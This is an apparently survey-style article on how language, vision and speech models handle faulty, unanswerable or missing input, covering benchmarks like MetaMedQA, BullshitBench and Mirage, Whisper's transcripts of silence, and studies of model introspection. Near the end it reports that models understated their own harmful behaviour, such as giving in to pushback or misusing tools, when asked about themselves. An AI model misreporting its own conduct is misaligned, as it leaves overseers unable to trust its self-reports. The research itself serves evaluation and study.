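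The marking is harsh in treating "None of the above" as wrong, since that is a defensible reply to a question about an organ that doesn't exist. Of the 100 questions about the invented organ, Jev answered 10 with "I don't know", 38 with "None of the above" and 52 with a medical option. Accepting "None of the above" would therefore raise its score on these items from 10 to 48 percent. It would help little with the other 62 unanswerable items, because Jev gave a medical answer to 52 of them (84 percent, by subtraction). Jev did worse on faulty questions that did not involve the invented organ, much as people miss the error more often when a question puts Moses on the ark than when it puts Nixon there.

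### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to decline to answer a faulty question, even though reasoning before answering gives it more opportunity to notice the fault. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each of two reasoning models with the model it was made from. One was a version of DeepSeek R1 made from Llama 3.3, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5. The models in each pair differ mainly in reasoning training, which reduced abstention on questions that called for it by an average of 24 percent. Abstention also fell in maths and science, where reasoning training helps most with sound questions.

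When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more of the sound problems, but its abstention rate on faulty ones stayed level or fell. It often invented the missing information and then used it in its calculations.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. When the markers counted these doubts as abstention, the models caught more faulty questions but also "abstained" on more sound ones. The doubts were not very selective, so a developer could not simply instruct a model to refuse whenever its reasoning contained uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) goes further and concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

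One likely cause is that every problem used in this kind of reasoning training has an answer. Developers reward the model for reaching an answer that a program can check, so objecting to a question earns no reward. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The early stages made the model better at abstaining in most situations, but worse when the text lacked a necessary detail. The last stage, which rewarded checkable answers, reduced abstention.

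Reasoning does not always hurt performance on these tests. The results for o1 were mixed when the researchers varied how much it reasoned, and in RefusalBench up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning changed Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-6 Sol recognised about 7 of MetaMedQA's 162 unanswerable items (4.3 percent) with no reasoning and 14 (8.6 percent) with a medium amount.

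### Detecting a fault when asked, and objecting unasked

A model might fail to flag a faulty question because it cannot detect the fault, or because it can but does not check for it while answering. Ahn and colleagues separated these possibilities by presenting the FaultyScience questions in three ways. In the first, they asked the model to answer. In the second, they also told it to explain any problem with the question that prevented an answer. In the third, they asked it whether the question had a flaw that ruled out a valid answer.

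| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked whether the question is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The figures are the share of faulty questions that each model recognised as faulty. Qwen recognised nearly all of them when asked directly, but only about one in nine when it was just answering the questions. One example was to calculate the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for a classifier with 95 percent accuracy, 90 percent precision and 85 percent recall on data with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. GPT-4 put the precision and recall into the formula and got 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it correctly replied that the three figures could not all be true, since 90 percent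 precision and 85 percent recall on such data imply an accuracy of about 88 percent.

#### What the models do instead

The researchers examined 646 questions whose faults GPT-4 had found only when asked. In about 35 percent of these cases, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, there are 543 club cards, and Jake takes 561 and then returns 111. GPT-4 answered 93 (543 − 561 + 111), although Jake could not have taken more cards than there were.

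In about a quarter of the cases, GPT-4 answered a part of the question that made sense by itself. For example, one student said that quenching a metal is the same as tempering it, then asked how enthalpy, a measure of energy, applies to metalworking. GPT-4 explained enthalpy but did not correct the false statement. In another 12 percent, it gave a generally helpful reply to a question too garbled to have a clear meaning.

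These patterns recall the children in Markman's experiment, who could draw the necessary inference about fish in the dark but did not do so spontaneously. Ahn and colleagues argue that deciding whether to answer or object is a separate task from writing an answer, but that models have no separate step for this decision because they generate text one token after another. To create one, they trained Qwen on its own answers and its own diagnoses of faulty questions, each labeled at the start with a marker for its type. The trained model first chose a marker and then wrote the corresponding kind of reply. Its score on FaultyScience without a hint rose from 10.8 to 67.8 percent, while its score on GPQA, a set of difficult but sound science questions, stayed at about 34 percent. This suggests that the information Qwen needed to object was largely available in the model before this training.

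#### How large the gap is

The table probably exaggerates the difference between detecting a fault and objecting to it. All 1,000 test questions were faulty, with no sound ones as controls, so a model that answered "yes, it has a problem" every time would score 100 percent in the last column. Asking whether something is wrong also suggests that something is. Much of Qwen's 95.0 percent may therefore reflect a tendency to report problems even in sound questions.

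The second reason is that a reply was marked as a success only if it identified the fault and did not answer a corrected version of the question. GPT-4 would have failed if it had pointed out that quenching differs from tempering and then explained enthalpy, although that reply would have served most users well.

Tests that include sound questions suggest that the gap is still real. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a general instruction describing when not to give a definite answer, the models abstained more often but did not object to many more sound questions. On MetaMedQA, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7 percent of the unanswerable items under the original instructions, and for 44.4 to 51.8 percent when Griot and colleagues warned it that such items existed. A warning cannot supply missing knowledge, so GPT-4o must have had at least some basis for doubt in many of the cases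 it had missed.

The gap has also led to a dispute about what MetaMedQA measures. *Could you be wrong* (2025) objects that a multiple-choice test cannot capture whether a model can examine its own thinking. After ChatGPT chose a medical answer to a question about the Glianorex, the paper's author asked it whether it could be wrong, and ChatGPT explained that the organ was fictional. To rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had read about the Glianorex in training, the author also made up a disease, "Clapzym Morphistic Disorder", and ChatGPT recognized that it was fictional too.

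This shows that ChatGPT could identify the fault when someone prompted it to reconsider. But it also listed several other reasons why its answer might be wrong, and it would presumably have listed some for a correct answer too. Such a list can help a doctor who already suspects a mistake, but a doctor who trusts the first answer has no reason to ask for it. The low score on MetaMedQA is the relevant result for the second doctor.

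### Nonsense in professional language

BullshitBench tests whether models will point out, without being asked, that a question sounds expert but means nothing. Its current version, Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* (2026), contains 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev used 13 techniques to write them, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it makes no sense. A legal question, for instance, treats the "fiduciary intensity" of a paragraph in a board resolution as if it were an established concept. All the words are familiar and the grammar is fine, so the usual signs of trouble are missing.

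Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply as green if it clearly rejects the premise, amber if it raises some problems but still goes along with the premise, or red if it treats the nonsense as valid. In results published earlier in 2026 by Arena, an AI evaluation company, the share of green replies ranged from 2 to 91 percent.

| Developer | Best model in Arena's results | Clear rejections |
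|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |

Anthropic's models took the first 11 places. Newer models did not always do better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37 percent, down from 48 percent for its predecessor. Larger models tended to score higher, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, did far worse than Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion. The differences between developers are so large that training is a more likely explanation than size. By May 2026 the repository listed 156 combinations of model and reasoning level. The latest addition, the chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly rejected the nonsense in 34 cases, partly challenged it in 39 and accepted it in 27.

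#### Does the test reward a style of reply?

In a critique of the benchmark, Ashita Orbis analysed 8,000 of its graded replies and argued that it measures both whether a model notices the nonsense and whether it refuses to go along with it. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash said that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and offered a way to score it. All three graders rated the reply red. Orbis searched the 3,242 red replies for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6 percent. A broader search that included words like "metaphor" brought the total to about 25 percent, but such words were more common in red replies than in green ones, so they are poor evidence of detection.

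The grading also puts long replies at a disadvantage, because graders were told to consider whether the answer outweighed the objection. Orbis compared 25 pairs of results from the same model at different levels of reasoning. More reasoning helped in 8 pairs, hurt in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. It made Claude models' replies slightly shorter and other models' replies longer, and scores tended to fall when replies grew, so some of the apparent harm from reasoning may come from the extra text around an objection.

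Gostev's choice has a good defence, which Orbis also presents. If a model recognises that a medical concept is invented but still gives a treatment plan based on it, the patient is no safer than if the model hadn't noticed. A test of what users end up believing should therefore give that reply a low score.

Orbis's figures also suggest that style explains only a small part of the difference between developers. On a scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models averaged 1.352 and OpenAI's 0.769. Counting red replies with explicit signs of detection as amber would raise the averages to 1.364 and 0.782, leaving the gap almost unchanged. This correction misses models that noticed the nonsense without mentioning it, which no test based only on replies can count.

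A more serious weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar technical term would get the highest score. Claude's 91 percent may reflect good judgment, a general tendency to reject unfamiliar terms, or both. To find out, a tester could add questions about real but obscure frameworks and count how many of those the models reject.

### Premises that a model can calculate with

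The tests so far vary the fault or the instructions. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) keeps both fixed and varies whether the model can use a made-up premise. Madiraju points out that most tests of unanswerable questions remove a fact the model needs. In practice, a model often receives a wrong fact instead of the right one, for example from a mistaken user or a poor search result.

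Madiraju added an unsupported premise to school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. In one problem, the reader can work out that Jones has 14 items but is given no price, and the final question asks for the total in dollars. One version of the question begins "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", which doesn't help to find the total. The other begins "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", which is also unsupported but allows a calculation.

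With the birthplace, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information and that nobody could determine the total. With the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the problem didn't state the price.

The full experiment used 150 problems, four models and four versions of each premise: usable or inert, and about either a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentions. Madiraju counted how often a reply stated that the question was unanswerable, and how often it gave an answer. Some replies did both, so the figures need not add up to 100 percent. These are the results for premises about a person in the problem:

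| Model | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, inert premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Models flagged the question 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use the premise, and answered 9 to 37 points more often. Every difference was statistically significant, even after correction for 16 comparisons. Mentioning a stranger instead of Jones did not remove the effect. In each family, flagging dropped less for the larger model, but it still dropped. All four models are small by current standards, and the largest has 26 billion parameters.

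A program scored the replies by searching for typical phrases, which introduces some error. When Madiraju checked 40 replies by hand, he found that the program missed some answers, especially those based on usable premises. He corrected the scoring rule and rescored all the replies, which made the effect larger. Forty replies are too few to rule out other bias.

#### Is the model wrong to accept the price?

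Madiraju himself gives the main objection to reading these results as failures. Someone who begins a question with "given that" is inviting the listener to assume what follows. Someone who asks for the total at $3 each may be entitled to set the price, and a person who refused to multiply would be unhelpful. No instruction in the main experiment told the models to reject premises from outside the problem. Answering $42 can therefore be sound conditional reasoning, and the experiment does not show that models fail to check premises when asked to.

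It does show that the models' objections depend on more than whether the text supports the premise, since the support was the same in both versions. The models pointed out that the price was missing when they had no number to use, but mostly didn't when they had one. They seem to check whether they have enough information to produce an answer, more than whether that information is well founded.

Madiraju also attached invented premises to questions about SQuAD passages. In some replies, the model wrote that the passage stated the premise, although only the question did. These replies are harder to excuse as cooperation, because a model can accept an assumption for the sake of argument without attributing it to the passage.

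In another experiment, he deleted an intermediate number from a worked solution or replaced it with a wrong one, then had Gemma-4-E2B carry on. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 97.9 percent of the time after a deletion, but only 34.5 percent after a replacement. It flagged the wrong number in about a third of cases. It could have caught the error by checking the number against the original problem.

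The pattern did not hold when models judged other people's solutions instead of answering. Gemma-4-26B rejected 29.3 percent of solutions containing an invented fact and 4.7 percent of those with a missing step, the reverse of what Madiraju had predicted. A missing step may be a less serious fault, though, because a reader can often fill it in.

#### A remedy that failed

Making a model decide how to handle a question before responding can worsen its performance. When Madiraju instructed Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT first, its accuracy on sound questions fell from 60.8 to 39.2 percent, and its correct rejections of self-contradictory questions fell from 30 to 5 percent.

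This result comes from one prompt on one small model, and Ahn and colleagues' trained version of Qwen, which also chooses a label first, did much better. This may be because Qwen learned when each label was appropriate from thousands of examples, whereas Gemma had only an instruction. Either way, requiring a model to check first does not guarantee that the check will be useful.

### Sound questions that models misread

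Tests with planted faults can show that a model detects a particular kind of fault, and those with good controls can distinguish this from general caution. They provide much less evidence about misreading, partly because of how researchers choose the questions. Muhamed and colleagues built the single-passage part of RefusalBench from 100 questions that all their leading models had answered correctly before any faults were added. This let them attribute any later failure to the faults, but it also removed the sound questions that those models tended to misread.

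Even if such questions stayed in, the usual marking could penalise a model for doubting its own reading. A model that objects to a sound question is marked as overcautious, although the user might need an objection such as "do you mean March or April?"

Madiraju's experiment gives some reason to think that models would find misreadings harder to notice than most planted faults. The models objected most readily when they had nothing to calculate with, and a misread text usually seems to contain everything needed for an answer. For example, "03/04/2027" gives a month whether it is read as 3 April or 4 March. None of these studies tested that prediction.

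## Tests with missing or unreadable input: absent images, noise and unknown languages

Models that accept images often describe one that nobody sent, and speech recognisers and document readers have similar problems. Madiraju's experiment suggests that a question about a missing image should be easy to reject, because the models objected most often when they had nothing to calculate with.

### Images that nobody sent

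The main evidence is *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026 (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, with ten questions in each, including brain scans, licence plates and floor plans. The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

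The researchers call it a mirage when a model describes a non-existent image without expressing doubt. On average, the models did this for more than 60 percent of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and said there were exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-5 also scored the replies by checking each one for any sign of doubt, so a reply that hedged about the diagnosis but never mentioned the missing image could have avoided being counted as a mirage.

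The rate rose to 90–100 percent for most models when the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Testers often use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. Without an image, the instruction works like a false premise because it implies that there is one.

Models noticed the missing image more often in chat apps than through APIs, perhaps because the apps have extra safeguards. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed this advantage.

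The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, so the results are better evidence of what mirages contain than of how often they occur. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest that this bias towards disease arises because images tend to enter training data when they show something noteworthy, so the image a model fills in is likely to do the same.

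### Answering as if there were an image, and guessing without one

Models can often answer questions about images correctly without receiving the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed, and the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. GPT-5.1, for example, answered 61.5 percent of a set of microscopy questions correctly with the images and 44 percent without them. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average without seeing any X-rays. The wording of a question and its answer options can evidently give away much of the answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the image.

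To find out whether the models were simply guessing, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 three of the tests again, still without images. This time they told it that the image was missing and asked it to take its best guess. Its accuracy fell in most categories. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

If GPT-5.1 had already detected that there was no image, the message would have added no information, and its accuracy should have stayed about the same. Asadi and colleagues therefore suggest that the model normally behaves as if there were an image and uses hidden patterns in the questions, but reasons more cautiously from the text when it is told that the image is missing.

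The contrast is suggestive but has other possible explanations. The message also told GPT-5.1 to guess and to give reasons, and either instruction might have lowered its accuracy. In both conditions, the prompt required GPT-5.1 to choose exactly one answer based on the image, with no accepted way to object, so it might have registered that the image was missing and complied anyway. The open-ended questions did allow models to object, but a model that didn't object might still have registered the absence.

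### Blank images in Italian medical questions

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, tested models on 60 multiple-choice questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, chosen because each required interpreting an image. Each model answered every question ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank placeholder.

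| Model | Released | Correct with real image | Correct with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2024 | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

Human candidates averaged 74.8 percent on the 2024 exam, so three of the models outscored them without a usable image. All four models sometimes described findings that were not there. In one case, Gemini 2.0 described a nonexistent bright signal on a brain scan and chose the wrong answer because of it.

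Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop as a sign that it relies more on images. But they also report that its score fell largely because it refused to answer. When asked about an endoscopy, for example, it said that it could not deduce anything from the image. The other models' higher scores include answers they supported with invented findings. So the model with the lowest score without images may have been the best at noticing that they were missing. Testers can't see this from accuracy unless they count refusals separately.

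### What newer models do

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Each question came with one of four images: the right one, a black one, one from a different field, or the wrong one from the same field, such as another chest X-ray. The researchers first asked the models only to answer the question, then asked them to answer it and classify the image as related, unrelated or blank.

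The study reports mirages as a share of all inputs. Since only three quarters of the images were unsuitable, multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable images that a model accepted:

| Model | Asked only to answer | Asked to classify the image too |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 100% | 100% |

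The first four models could evidently detect most unsuitable images but rarely flagged them unless asked. They classified between 82 and 89 percent of all images, suitable and unsuitable, correctly, so they were not simply rejecting everything. Phi-3.5-Vision, by contrast, accepted few unsuitable images, but only because it labelled nearly every image "unrelated".

The rates in the first column are probably too high, because the prompt called for a direct answer and the scorer checked only whether the response expressed uncertainty. It would have counted a correct description of the wrong image as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues used a scorer that had information about what each image showed, and found that an instruction to answer directly raised a smaller Qwen model's mirage rate from 44.7 to 89.9 percent.

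Anthropic tests a related failure, in which a prompt mentions a missing attachment or contains an unfilled template placeholder. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, one set of 500 prompts covers such missing context and another covers tools that the model does not have. Mythos Preview reportedly avoided fabrication 84.8 percent of the time. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. Its greater tendency to guess about facts therefore did not extend to missing input.

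#### Teaching a model that an image can be missing

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to two features of ordinary training. The first is that ignoring the image may cost a model little. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, then the extra training loss of the best model that ignores images is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is no for 95 percent of the X-rays, and the image always settles it. A model that ignores the X-rays pays an average penalty of only 0.29 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit if half the answers were yes. The second feature is that ordinary training examples always include the right image, so the model never learns what to do without it.

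The researchers therefore trained models on questions paired with black and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct reply. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

| Image | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From a different field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The model also refused more questions that came with the right image, 14.8 percent instead of 2.6 percent. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about genuine images did not have the same benefit, and left a mirage rate of 77.3 percent in a separate comparison. Apparently a model can learn to object to faulty questions but still not object when the image is missing.

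### Transcripts of silence

A speech recogniser can indicate that it detected no speech by returning an empty transcript. Whisper, a widely used recogniser that OpenAI first released in 2022, seldom does this. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested several versions on 1,810 clips without speech. It also measured how many spoken phrases each version recovered, to check that versions returning empty transcripts were not also missing real speech.

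| Version | Words over silence | Words over music | Words over other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 (2022) | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| large-v3 (2023) | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| large-v3-turbo (2024) | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malaysian version of turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

None of the three OpenAI versions returned an empty transcript for any clip. Even transcripts without words contained something, such as a full stop. Much of the invented text is stock phrases like "thank you for watching". Like mirages, these phrases draw on what is common in the training data, but they are much more repetitive.

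Other estimates are lower. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* found that large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of inputs without speech. Differences in audio and settings may account for the gap. Whisper also estimates the probability that nobody is speaking, and a system can discard the transcript when that probability is high. Zolkepli did not use Whisper's usual fallback procedures, and he points out that some popular software for running the model lacks this cut-off, so it can keep a transcript even when Whisper gives a high probability that nobody is speaking.

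Invented text is much rarer in recordings of people talking. A 2024 study cited by Zolkepli used more than 13,000 clips from a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, and about 1 percent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. The rate was higher for speakers who paused longer. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes adding noises before or after speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly, because such additions trigger many inventions.

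The Malaysian version had learned from recordings without speech to output no text, but it also missed most of the phrases Whisper tends to invent when someone really said them, and it left out 58 percent of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on both recordings without speech and recordings of people really saying the phrases. His best version produced text for only 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases. It still produced text for 47.8 percent of a harder set of recordings, which he had selected because large-v3 failed on them.

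### Illegible pages and unfamiliar languages

A damaged page gives a model incomplete evidence of the text. Language models can fill the gaps from context, which often helps but makes their errors harder to spot. If a smudge hides the dose on a prescription and the model guesses "50 mg", the guess looks just as convincing as a dose the model could read.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five models with traditional text-recognition software on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers changed characters on the page, every model strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional programs did. The models also made errors that the programs did not, such as repeating text endlessly or switching to another script. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) finds that models silently correct imperfect text when they should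 copy it as written. These misreadings make the result look better, so a historian who wants to know how a clerk spelled a name gets a tidier spelling with no sign of the change.

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide guessing. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which examines historical documents from Uruguay, points out that many tests consist mostly of clean scans in modern language, so a high score may partly reflect good guesses. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a test to tell reading from guessing. They blurred or covered parts of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions and marked which pixels were still reliable.

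A model can learn to decline more questions when images are hard to read. Ahmed and colleagues trained one model on data that included black and wrong images. It declined 29.2 percent of questions about suitable images and 63.0 percent when those images were blurred.

With an unfamiliar language, the input is intact but the model cannot make sense of it. Zolkepli tested Whisper on 20 clips in each of 58 languages and measured the character error rate, which is

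(wrong characters + missing characters + extra characters) ÷ characters in the correct transcript.

Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 0.01 for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but 1.44 for Somali, 1.58 for Khmer and 1.81 for Amharic. An empty transcript would score exactly 1, because every character would be missing, so in the last three languages Whisper did worse on average than if it had written nothing. An empty transcript would also have avoided presenting wrong text as the speaker's words. The score does not show how much of the text was invented and how much was a poor attempt at the real words.

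### What an outside check can repair

Before the model starts to answer, an ordinary program can check that a file arrived. This check is enough to catch a failed upload if the program then stops the request or tells the user. It doesn't show whether the file is blank, illegible or about something else. An incorrect report can do harm, as the line "Number of attachments: 1" did in the Stanford study.

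Further checks catch some of the remaining problems. Simple pixel statistics identify nearly all blank images. To catch wrong images, Miah and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text. Combined with a check for blank images, it let through about 10 percent of unsuitable images. CLIP's match score separated suitable images from those of a different field well (AUROC 0.905), but did less well when the wrong image came from the same field (0.740). For one set of chest X-rays, the score did no better than chance.

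A model can't detect some mismatches from the image and the question alone. If a hospital's software attaches another patient's X-ray to the question "Is there a fracture?", the model receives a sensible question and a relevant image. The software would have to compare patient records to find the mistake.

Asking the model the same question several times does little to expose mirages. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the variation among sampled answers separated suitable from unsuitable images with an AUROC of only 0.606, while the model's own classification of the image reached 0.824. A developer can also compare the model's answer with the one it gives without the image. If the two match, the model may not have used the image, but they will also match when the image supports the answer the model would have guessed from the question alone.

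For audio, a voice detector can stop a recogniser from transcribing silence or music, but it would let the Amharic recordings through because they contain speech. To catch those, the system would also have to identify the language and have a measure of how well the recogniser handles it.

### How far the comparison with unnoticed blindness goes

Mirages can be described using Michel and colleagues' three steps for noticing blindness: expecting to see something, comparing that with what arrives, and drawing a conclusion about one's sight. A question about an X-ray should lead the model to expect an image, find that none arrived, and conclude that it cannot answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it instead fills the gap with a likely image, much as some patients with Anton syndrome may mistake their mental images for sight. Models do better when they have to classify the image, which suggests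 that many can make the comparison but often do not make it, or do not act on it, unprompted.

This is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that models go through these steps. The patients have also lost an ability, whereas a model that describes a missing X-ray can still process the next image it receives. It should notice a fault in the input rather than in itself. The comparison fits Whisper's Amharic transcripts better in this respect, because the recording is fine and the fault is in the recogniser.

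## Self-knowledge studies: predicting one's own performance and reporting one's own states

A chat assistant will readily say whether it can read a language or expects to solve a problem, whereas a speech recogniser that fails on Amharic can signal the problem only by returning an empty transcript. Researchers have tried to find out whether the assistant's statements reflect its internal states.

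### Why a correct self-report is weak evidence

A model that correctly predicts it will get a physics question wrong may have detected something about its own state. But someone else could have made the same prediction from the question alone, because most models fail on very hard questions. The model may also be repeating what people write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to.

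Shared difficulty can make even a measurement of a model's hidden states look like self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared predicting whether a model's answer is right from that model's hidden states with predicting it from a different model's. If both models fail on the same questions, the second method can work nearly as well as the first. The researchers therefore looked at questions where the models' results differed. When a model's own hidden states predicted better on these questions, they were also better at predicting whether other models' answers were right, so they were probably just more informative in general.

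### The test for privileged access

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer cannot get from its inputs and outputs. Felix Binder and colleagues published the standard test in 2024, in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model, A, to predict its own behaviour from records of that behaviour, and trained another model, B, on the same records. The quantity of interest is

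self-advantage = accuracy of A predicting A − accuracy of B predicting A.

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. Model A predicted its own responses, and model B, trained on records of A's behavior, predicted A's responses too. A typical item gave the model a hypothetical question and asked for the second character of the reply A would write. If both models were right 60 percent of the time, A would have shown no self-knowledge beyond what the records could teach another model. If A reached 60 percent and B only 50, the extra ten points might reflect information about A that only A can access. The study found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

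There are two objections to reading this as introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that B may predict A badly because the two models differ, not because A can look inside itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that A may use something B lacks, but note that A could be simulating its own reply. It would start to process the hypothetical question like any other and read off the second character of its reply. If A misread the question, the simulation would repeat the misreading.

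A second test used sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence and judged the temperature at which they had written it, and other models judged the same sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of models, the models judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models. This test is rather harsh, because temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its scores for the possible next tokens, so there may be little inside the network to detect.

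### Stated judgments of grammar

Song and colleagues dealt with the likeness of models directly. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one of them grammatical and the other not. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

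If a model assigns "The keys are here" 100 times the probability of "The keys is here", ΔDirect is about 4.6. For the stated measure, the researchers asked the model in words which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. When a question included both sentences, they asked it with the sentences in each order to cancel any preference for the first option.

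If a model can consult its own knowledge, its statements should match its own probabilities better than they match any other model's, even a nearly identical one's. The 21 models included nearly identical versions of a model called OLMo, trained from different random starting values.

All the models judged grammar better than chance, both in their stated answers and in the probabilities they assigned, but the two methods often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, was about 0.25. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's statements fit its own probabilities no better than expected from how similar the models were. Song and colleagues got the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a text, even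 when the text was a string of random words, where there is no right answer that could make all the models agree.

### The same question for newer models

Song and colleagues allowed that larger, closed models might do better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes frontier models and finds no sign that they do. Its nine evaluations measured how often models showed behaviours such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and the models had to predict those rates. Their predictions were just as accurate when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when they were asked about themselves. A model's own answers also predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did. The only reliable effect of asking in the first person was that models understated their harmful behaviour.

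Training does not necessarily create privileged access either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved substantially, but each predicted the other model just as well when trained on that model's records.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found, by contrast, that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. The conflict may come partly from the task, since explaining one answer is different from predicting general habits. But Song and colleagues' objection applies, because the other explainers came from different families, and a very similar model might have explained the answers just as well.

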